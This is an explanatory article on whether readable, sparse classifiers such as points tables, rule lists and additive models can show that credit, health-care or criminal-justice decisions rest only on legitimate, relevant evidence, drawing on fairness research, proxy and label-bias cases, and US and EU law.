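# Can transparent, sparse models show that a classifier relies only on task-relevant evidence?

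## What does it mean for a classifier to rely only on relevant evidence?

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that assigns each case to a category such as "approve" or "refuse". Lenders, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, an inspection or a place in a treatment programme. Regulators and the people affected often want to know what these decisions are based on. Some developers answer that anyone can inspect the model's inputs, that a short list of features determines the result, and that nothing on the list is objectionable.

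A model is transparent if a person can read and follow its whole calculation, and sparse if it uses few of the features available to it. Many models are both, and having one helps a developer show what evidence a classifier relies on. How much it helps depends on the claim, because "this classifier relies only on relevant evidence" can mean at least three different things.

### A small loan example

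Suppose a lender uses a points table to decide who gets a personal loan. The application form records each applicant's annual income, missed payments in the last two years, college attended, and sex. A feature is a single piece of information that a model uses, and the points table uses everything on the form except sex. It gives one point for an income above $40,000, one for having no missed payments, and one for attending a college whose former students rarely default on their loans. The lender approves applicants with two or more points.

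Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic that law or policy forbids using as the basis for a decision. US credit law, for example, forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other factors (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

The target is what the lender wants to predict, which is whether this applicant would repay this loan. The label is the recorded value a model learns from, and it is rarely quite the same as the target. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) analysed credit data in which a person counted as in default after failing to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days. At a credit score of 620, a common cut-off, the chance of default by that definition was 18%, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

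Task-relevant evidence is information that bears on the target and that the lender may legitimately use. So there are two ways for an input to fail, and the "legitimately" part splits again, which gives three claims:

1. *No forbidden input.* Changing an applicant's sex, and nothing else, never changes the decision.
2. *No stand-in.* No permitted input does the work of a forbidden one.
3. *Relevance.* Every input in use bears on what the decision is really about, which here is repayment.

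### What each claim requires

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, give the no-forbidden-input claim an exact form. They divide the data about a person into a legitimate part, x_l, and a forbidden part, x_d. A classifier C is legitimate if and only if

C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for every x_l and every pair of values x_d and x_d′.

In the loan example, x_l is income, payment record and college, and x_d is sex. Changing only the entry for sex on any form must leave the decision the same. The points table meets this condition. A classifier that is legitimate in this sense never needs the forbidden inputs, since their values don't affect its decisions.

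The definition is narrower than the word "legitimate" suggests. It depends on a list of permitted inputs, and Le Merrer and Trédan let that list be any subset of the inputs. If the lender permitted "first name" and gave a point for names common among men, the table would still count as legitimate. The definition also covers only decisions, not the arithmetic behind them. Suppose the table gave men an extra half point. Every other row is worth a whole point and approval starts at two, so the half point would never change a decision, and the table would pass although anyone reading it would object. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, the half point would matter, so "decision" has to cover everything the score determines.

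The no-stand-in claim is false for the first-name table because the table uses a proxy, which is a permitted feature, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues call the policy of leaving out protected attributes "fairness through unawareness" and judge it ineffective because other features can often be used to predict those attributes.

The college row in the example comes from a real dispute. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, describes a "scorecard model" for refinancing loans, with variables and weights chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants, and that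 the company never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations. It settled for $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the variable, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The allegation about the variable was one of disparate impact, meaning unequal effects from a rule that is neutral on its face, so it didn't depend on race being an input. In April 2026, a federal rule effectively removed disparate impact as a ground of liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains.

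The claim that a classifier uses no proxies for race, sex or age is almost impossible to meet if read strictly, because most useful facts about a person's finances have some correlation with these traits. Anyone who makes the claim needs to say how much information about a trait an input must carry, and how much it must influence the decision, to count as a proxy. Tests for proxies differ mainly in how they set these two thresholds.

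Relevance is a separate matter. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies the rule with perfect consistency, it is arbitrary, because sneaker colour does not help the team win. A lender's rule that gave a point for forms in black ink would also be arbitrary, even if men and women of every race used black ink equally often. The Earnest dispute also concerned relevance, since the Attorney General alleged that the company had no firm procedure for determining whether the variables it picked would predict default at all.

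An input can satisfy one claim and fail another. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) discuss a coding test for software engineers on a safety-critical project. The score is plainly relevant to the job, but it may also correlate with a protected attribute. They call such a feature critical and would exempt the disparity that comes from it. They would let an employer use reference letters, however, only to the extent that the letters add no disparity of their own. Forbidden inputs can also be informative. If one group repays loans more often than another, group membership improves the prediction, but the law still forbids using it.

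In practice people conflate these claims. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles on how explanations of AI systems affect fairness, and found many of their assertions vague about the kind of fairness involved. One article it quotes treats an algorithm as fair if it makes no explicit use of protected features. This is only the no-forbidden-input claim, which the names table would satisfy.

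### Why "only" is hard to establish

Two applicants who differ only in income and get different decisions are enough to show that a classifier uses income. To show that it relies only on relevant evidence, we must show that no forbidden input affects the decision for any possible applicant. Testing many applicants without finding a counterexample doesn't prove this, though finding one would refute it.

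Le Merrer and Trédan call the counterexample an incoherent pair, meaning two people with identical legitimate features but different decisions. They prove that a classifier fails their definition exactly when it has at least one such pair, so checking every possible pair would show whether it meets the definition. This is easy for the points table. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of applicant, so comparing a man and a woman of each kind takes eight comparisons.

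Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank clients by 24 features and classes them as good or bad risks. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, a combined field for sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 profiles that the networks had not trained on, replaced each profile's forbidden values with those of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed. Swapping the sex and status field changed 0.27% of decisions, swapping the foreigner field changed 2.27%, and swapping all four changed 4.25%.

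So these networks did use the forbidden inputs, and an outside tester could easily have missed it. Le Merrer and Trédan estimate that a tester would need 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of catching the use of sex and status, and 301 for the foreigner field. (A direct calculation from the average rates gives somewhat lower figures, about 1,700 and 200.) That confidence also depends on how often swaps flip the decision. A tester who finds no flips in 2,555 pairs has good reason to think that the classifier flips on fewer than 0.27% of swaps, but it could still flip for one applicant in a million.

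The other two claims are also easier to refute than to prove, though refuting them takes more than a pair of forms. Showing that the college row is a proxy requires data on which groups attend which colleges. Clearing each permitted input individually wouldn't prove that there are no proxies, because Dutta and colleagues describe cases in which two features each contain no information about the protected attribute but together contain some. One black-ink row is enough to refute the relevance claim, while defending it requires justifying every row.

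### Why people expect short, readable models to help

Against this background the appeal of the points table is obvious. Nobody has to submit 2,555 pairs of forms to find out whether it uses sex. It has three rows, sex isn't in any of them, and that holds for every applicant who will ever apply, provided the table really is what makes the decision. Reading has replaced sampling. (The full argument for transparent models, and its limits, come under "What does reading a sparse model establish?")

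A readable model can also expose a problem quickly. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) fitted a logistic regression, which has one readable weight per feature, to data on 6,167 people from COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The weights showed that being under 25 and being African American pushed a person most strongly towards the "high risk" label. The regression was 74.5% accurate, compared with 73.8% for a neural network on the same data. However, Alikhademi and colleagues caution that a reader of those weights could easily overlook proxies, unbalanced data or mistakes in preparing the data.

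An older argument, unrelated to statistics, comes from bureaucracies, which usually have to make important decisions about people openly, using correct and relevant information, and with a chance for the person to challenge and correct them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that automated decisions should meet the same expectations, since they mostly replace bureaucracies rather than one official's private judgement. A short model makes such challenges practical. A loan applicant who scores one point can see which rows led to the rejection, notice that the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, and complain.

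But applicants have to be told the reasons. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest staff who declined an application picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, and that versions of this menu left out educational variables that the models used. If that is right, some applicants could not have learned that their college had counted against them, even if people inside the company could understand the scorecard.

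Deck and colleagues also report the opposing view that a decision can be perfectly auditable and still unfair, so auditability settles little of what matters. On this view, an auditor who cares about who gets loans should measure that directly, and explanations may only mislead.

### What approval rates and error rates measure

Two measures of that kind come up throughout the debate. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, holds when every group has the same approval rate. The false positive rate, for a lender, is the share of approvals among people who would go on to default. (A real lender can't observe this fully, because nobody learns what refused applicants would have done with the money.)

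Suppose the loan example has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and that 80 in each group would repay and 20 would default. Two rules, both simpler than the points table, could decide who gets a loan. The *split rule* approves men with no missed payments and women who earn more than $40,000. The *record rule* approves anyone with no missed payments. Suppose also that payment records predict repayment less accurately for the women, perhaps because joint accounts appear under a husband's name.

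| Rule | Group | Approved, of 80 who would repay | Approved, of 20 who would default | Approval rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split rule | Men | 60 | 5 | 65% | 25% |
| Split rule | Women | 60 | 5 | 65% | 25% |
| Record rule | Men | 60 | 5 | 65% | 25% |
| Record rule | Women | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

The split rule scores perfectly on both measures even though it uses sex directly. It grants a loan to a man with a clean record and an income of $30,000 but denies one to a woman with an otherwise identical form. The record rule doesn't use sex at all, and it scores badly on both measures. The measures describe how decisions and errors are distributed across groups, which matters a great deal to the people in those groups, but very different rules can produce the same distribution.

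Dutta and colleagues give a starker example, in which a job advertisement is shown to men with strong coding skills and to women with weak ones. If half of each sex is skilled, half the men and half the women see the advertisement, so statistical parity holds exactly even though no skilled woman sees it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, generalise the point after surveying more than 300 publications, arguing that a model can meet every standard criterion for fair outputs while its reasoning is deeply unfair. Some researchers have made the reverse error of taking a low weight on protected features as a guarantee of statistical parity. Deck and colleagues explain that a low weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity.

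Hardt and colleagues show that no statistic computed only from outcomes, groups and scores can establish whether a classifier relies only on relevant evidence. They construct two worlds in which group membership, A, and repayment, Y, are each either +1 or −1. In the first, the lender has a feature that is effectively a copy of A, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and a record of financial activity equal to Y plus random noise. The most accurate score is their sum, A + Y + noise. Within each group, scores therefore cluster around A + 1 for people who repay and A − 1 for people who don't. In the second world, the lender has a single feature, income, which falls into the same two clusters within each group, and repayment depends on income alone. The most accurate score is income itself.

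With the right choice of probabilities, outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Statistical parity, the false positive rate and every other measure built from those three quantities are therefore also identical, even though one lender penalizes people for their group through a proxy and the other scores them on their income. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) extends this point to most proposed fairness criteria, which have the same limitation because they depend only on joint distributions of this sort.

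Hardt and colleagues point out that all three features could be in the same dataset, with the income column equal to the sum of the language and activity columns. Even with all of that data, an analyst who didn't know what the columns meant or which of them influenced repayment couldn't tell which lender was which.

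## Who decides which evidence is relevant to the task?

That analyst doesn't know what the lender is trying to predict or which facts about a person the lender may use to predict it, and no dataset contains this information. Relevance depends on both, and US courts treat it that way. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes some fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the case. A driver's eyesight is relevant to a dispute about a collision but not to one about unpaid rent. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

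The loan example works the same way. If the target is repayment, a record with no missed payments counts in an applicant's favour. But a lender that makes much of its money from late fees might choose profit as its target, and one or two missed payments might then count in the applicant's favour. A high income might earn a point under either target, so a reader couldn't tell from that row which one the lender chose. The table doesn't show the norm either. The rows for sex and income involve the same arithmetic, and only a reader who knows credit law can tell that the row for sex shouldn't be there.

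People commonly use three kinds of standard to decide whether a feature is relevant: how well it predicts, what experts or the public think of using it, and what the law permits. These standards often give different results.

### Predictive value

The statistical standard is the most mechanical. A feature X is relevant to a label Y, given the model's other features Z, if knowing X changes the probability of Y for at least some people:

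P(Y | X, Z) ≠ P(Y | Z).

To check this, a developer can fit the model with and without X and compare the two on people whose data was used to fit neither. The answer depends on what Z contains. An applicant's college might predict default when the lender knows nothing else, but stop predicting it once the lender also knows the applicant's income. The answer also depends on the population, since a pattern among recent graduates in one state may not hold elsewhere.

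This standard admits much evidence that most people would call irrelevant. If the best running club in town happened to give its members red sneakers, sneaker colour would predict speed, and the coach who picks a team by sneaker colour would meet the standard.

A feature that a norm rules out can still improve predictions. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two algorithms for predicting colorectal cancer risk, one that uses race and one that doesn't. Records of family history miss more cases for Black patients, so "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk for them. The race-blind algorithm underpredicted their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half that it ranked as highest-risk, compared with 74.4% for the algorithm that used race. If a hospital offered screening to the highest-risk half, fewer Black patients would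 be offered it under the race-blind algorithm.

A deeper problem is that the test measures relevance to the label, which may not be what anyone cares about.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Unlike most outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later health records.

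The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if the algorithm scored them above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developer had left race out, and each input looked like something a doctor might reasonably consult.

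Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need for care. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The cause was the label the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases. A Black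 patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, and predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have fixed this.

To estimate the effect on admissions, a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients above that cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is a measure of the gap, and no real model produced the 46.5% figure.

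They also tested what a developer could achieve by changing the label. They trained new models in the same way, again without race, to predict either total cost or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the cost model and 26.7% under the conditions model. The price was a poorer forecast of spending: the patients whom the conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. (A count of recorded conditions is an imperfect label too, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.)

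Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced the bias on one measure by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth Review.

Predicting cost was a defensible choice. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this type. With the same inputs and calculation, the algorithm was close to unbiased for a hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients, but badly biased for one that wanted to find its sickest. Someone who read the whole model and also learned that its label was cost might have suspected this bias,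 but measuring it required health records.

Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, but their expert judgement corrected only a little of the shortfall in Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been picked.

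### Arrests and offences

Criminal justice has a similar problem. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records mostly show whether police arrested them again. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, note that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people. Suppose two people offend equally often but police patrol only one of their streets. That person will have more arrests, so a home address will predict arrest without predicting crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that removing geography from a risk model can make it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. In that case, a developer who kept every feature that improved arrest predictions would keep geography and make the model less accurate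 about crime.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested the effect of biased labels. In seven datasets, they changed some favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a disadvantaged group, then trained models on the altered data and tested them against the original labels. Biased labels combined with strong proxies could do far more harm than having few members of the group in the training data. Labels from past welfare investigations may also be biased, a concern that arose in Amsterdam (see "What happened when Amsterdam screened welfare applications with a transparent model?").

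Like the labels, the inputs have this problem. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that a person's number of previous offences can reflect historical racial bias in policing. Yet most people consider a criminal record one of the fairest things a court could use.

### What people think it is fair to use

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about the COMPAS risk tool. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then saw ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, each with a sample question, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was fair to use. These are the answers of the 196 respondents from Amazon's Mechanical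 Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks:

| Information about the defendant | Fair | Neutral | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 7% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 9% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 7% | 64% |
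| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 7% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 8% | 71% |

The other 380 respondents, whose demographics were closer to those of the US population, ranked the items similarly but agreed with one another less.

Most respondents objected to half of the ten items on the list. None of the ten is race or sex, and a developer who removed only protected attributes would have kept them all.

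Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked respondents to rate each item on eight properties, such as whether it is private, whether a person can choose to change it, and whether it can be measured reliably. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point multiplying by 2.47 the odds that a respondent would call the item fair. The next largest effects were for whether the item could cause the defendant to breach bail (1.29) and whether it was reliable (1.27). Respondents' views on whether using the item would hurt protected groups had no significant effect. The result for relevance needs some care because respondents rated whether the information "is relevant for making this decision", which is close to asking whether a judge should use it.

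Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a single simple model could predict from the eight ratings whether someone would call an item fair, with about 88% accuracy. They conclude that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about the facts, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes someone more likely to breach bail. They hope that better data could settle some of these disputes. That may be optimistic for questions of cause and effect, since Kusner and Loftus stress that many causal models can fit the same dataset, and a researcher needs experiments or outside knowledge to choose between them.

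People's views on whether a feature is fair to use also change when they learn about its effects, which a list of feature names doesn't show. For *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 200 workers about each of nine facts in the Broward County records. They asked whether it was fair to use the fact at all, if it made predictions more accurate, and if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Approval rose when the fact improved accuracy and fell substantially when it increased this disparity.

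The same researchers then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine facts, and counted how many people considered every fact in a combination fair. When they considered only models that few people objected to, the most accurate ones relied on prior offences and details of the current charge. When they accepted objections from up to 55% of people, the most accurate model used only prior offences and age. That model was short, readable and accurate, but about half of the respondents objected to at least one of the facts it used.

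It also matters who answers the survey. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 people in the United States in December 2021 to rate the fairness of using eight similar features. On a five-step political scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", each step to the right added about 0.24 points to the average fairness rating, or roughly one point out of seven between the extremes. People across the political spectrum still ranked the features in nearly the same order, so they would probably agree on which feature to drop first but not on how many to drop.

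In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than others did. The study can't show that the hearing changed their minds. Fewer than 15% of respondents had attended one, so a majority vote would give them little say. The researchers recommend including people with this experience in the bodies that oversee such tools.

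### What US law asks of a lender

Disparate treatment, one of the two main theories in US discrimination law, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It concerns the reasons for a decision and includes deliberately using a stand-in for the attribute, such as when a lender chooses a postcode rule to exclude Black applicants. Showing that the attribute or its stand-in is predictive is generally no defence.

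Disparate impact, which came up in the Earnest case, concerns both outcomes and reasons. The Supreme Court set out the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The Court ruled against the company because these requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate and the company hadn't shown that either was related to job performance. Under later law, a worker first shows that a neutral rule has unequal effects. The employer must then show a business necessity for the rule. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

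The law addresses relevance to a target through the business necessity test. The official commentary on federal credit rules used to apply this test to loans, using the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft. This requirement might exclude more women than men, but a lender could probably keep it by showing a clear relationship between income and creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

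Federal credit regulators no longer ask this question. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed removing it from those rules. The April 2026 rule mentioned earlier deleted the "effects test" from the regulation, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule has an effective date of July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

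The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB concludes that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the Act came into force, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree with the bureau. The rule also does not change other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and states can enforce their own laws.

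When a lender refuses an application, federal rules still entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. The drop-down menu in the Earnest case allegedly didn't meet this requirement.

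But the duty only requires lenders to disclose which factors drove a decision, not to justify using them. In the official commentary's example, a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose this reason even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. For the points table, "college attended" would likewise satisfy the duty.

The credit rules do require evidence of predictive value in one case. A lender may score an applicant's age only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". But the lender may not count old age against anyone, even if it is predictive.

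### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers that develop "high-risk" systems and the deployers that use them. These systems include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the duties of each party. A provider must make the system clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and representative for the system's intended purpose, and must tell people when it uses such a system in decisions about them.

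The Act explicitly ties relevance to a purpose, but the provider largely defines that purpose. A health-care company could state its purpose as predicting costs, which would make insurance claims highly relevant data. Hummel and colleagues also observe that the Act specifies obligations without concrete technical requirements.

Companies owe most of these duties to each other. Article 86, however, requires deployers to give an affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not limit how far results may differ between groups.

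The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act but covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it probably depends on the same dates.

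An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already entitles anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she lacked the financial standing to pay for it.

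The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

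The ruling covers the reasons for a decision, not outcomes across groups, which fall under other laws. A lender with a points table could satisfy much of the ruling with one sentence, such as "With no missed payments, you would have been approved," and could just as easily write a similar sentence about the applicant's college.

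## What does reading a sparse model establish?

A sentence of that kind tells one applicant about one decision, but someone who can read the lender's whole table can check every decision it could produce, including those about people who haven't applied yet. How much this check proves depends on the form of the model and on which of the three claims is being tested.

### Scoring systems, rule lists and additive models

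The points table in the loan example is a scoring system. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, define scoring systems as sparse linear models with whole-number weights. Doctors have written hundreds of these tables by hand, but an algorithm can also find them. The Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM, chooses the weights λ that minimise

Σ 1[yᵢ(xᵢ·λ) ≤ 0] + C‖λ‖₀.

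Here xᵢ holds the features of person i, xᵢ·λ is that person's total after subtracting the threshold, and yᵢ is the label, either +1 or −1. The first term counts the people the table misclassifies. The second counts the non-zero weights, which are the rows of the table, and multiplies them by a penalty C that the developer sets. If C is 5, an extra row is worth adding only if it removes more than five errors. The formula doesn't consider whether a feature is legitimate, so if the developer leaves sex in the data and a row for sex removes six errors, the table will include that row.

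A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a reader applies in order. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction, and a default covers everyone else. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a rule list that predicts whether someone's salary is high or low. Its second rule predicts "low" for single people, and its third predicts "high" for private-sector workers with a bachelor's degree. A single private-sector worker with a bachelor's degree therefore gets "low", unless a large capital gain has already triggered the first rule. Someone who read only the third rule would wrongly expect "high".

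CORELS, an algorithm for finding rule lists, minimises the error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.005, a rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by more than half a percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can discard any opening sequence of rules once it has shown that no continuation would beat the best list so far. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports that CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no better one exists. The proof covers only lists built from the developer's candidate conditions, and it compares them only on error rate and length.

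An additive model replaces points with curves. It computes

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a graph for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. In a classifier the score is usually the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50% and a score of −2.2 means about 10%. A reader can look up a person's value on each graph and add the heights.

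The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its graphs from many tiny decision trees. The fitting method, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied to hospital data, goes roughly as follows:

1. Start every prediction at the baseline.
2. Take one feature and fit a small tree, using that feature alone, to the errors that remain. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's graph.
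3. Do the same for the next feature, and go round all the features many times.
4. Repeat the process on random resamples of the data and average the graphs. The spread between resamples gives error bars.
5. Rank all the pairs of features by how well they explain the leftover errors, and add heat maps for the best few.

Each tree in the main stage uses only one feature, so thousands of trees can be added up into one graph per feature without losing any of the calculation. There can still be too many graphs to read. Caruana and colleagues fitted a model with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 graphs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

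### What a missing feature proves

The strongest result about readable models is that if a feature appears nowhere in the complete decision rule, changing that feature alone can't change the decision. The rule computes each decision from the features it contains, so two applicants who match on all of those must get the same result. Reading the rule therefore proves the no-forbidden-input claim without any data about people.

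The proof requires the complete rule, though. Suppose a lender has one points table for men and another for women. Neither table has a row for sex, but staff choose which table to use by the applicant's sex. Decisions would also depend on sex if the cut-off differed between men and women, and might if a manager overrode some refusals. The published table must also be the one that the lender's software uses.

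The result also covers only changes to one entry while everything else on the form stays fixed. The remaining features may still carry information about the missing one (see "Can permitted features stand in for a protected attribute?").

### When a printed row makes a difference

A feature can appear in a rule without ever affecting a decision, like the half point for men in the earlier version of the loan table. Readers need a way to tell which rows can affect a decision, and *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) provides an exact method for classifiers with yes-or-no features.

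They define a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the applicant's other features are. Removing any fact from the set would lose the guarantee. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it, and a classifier biased if it can make at least one biased decision. This is the same condition as Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pair, and much narrower than the everyday meaning of "biased".

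A lender might score applicants using a table with three features. An income above $40,000 earns one point, a record with no missed payments earns one point, and being a man earns half a point. The lender is considering two cut-offs.

| Income above $40,000 | No missed payments | Sex | Total | Cut-off of 2 | Cut-off of 1½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Man | 2½ | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Woman | 2 | Approve | Approve |
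| Yes | No | Man | 1½ | Refuse | Approve |
| Yes | No | Woman | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Man | 1½ | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | Woman | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Man | ½ | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Woman | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |

With a cut-off of 2, the only sufficient reason for an approval is {high income, clean record}. A refusal has {low income}, {missed payment} or both as sufficient reasons. Sex appears in none of these reasons, so its half point never changes a decision.

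With a cut-off of 1½, an approval can have three sufficient reasons: {high income, clean record}, {high income, man} and {clean record, man}. All three apply to a man with a high income and a clean record. The decision about him isn't biased, because the first reason doesn't include sex and a woman with the same income and record would also get the loan. But the second reason shows that sex must change the table's decision for some other applicant.

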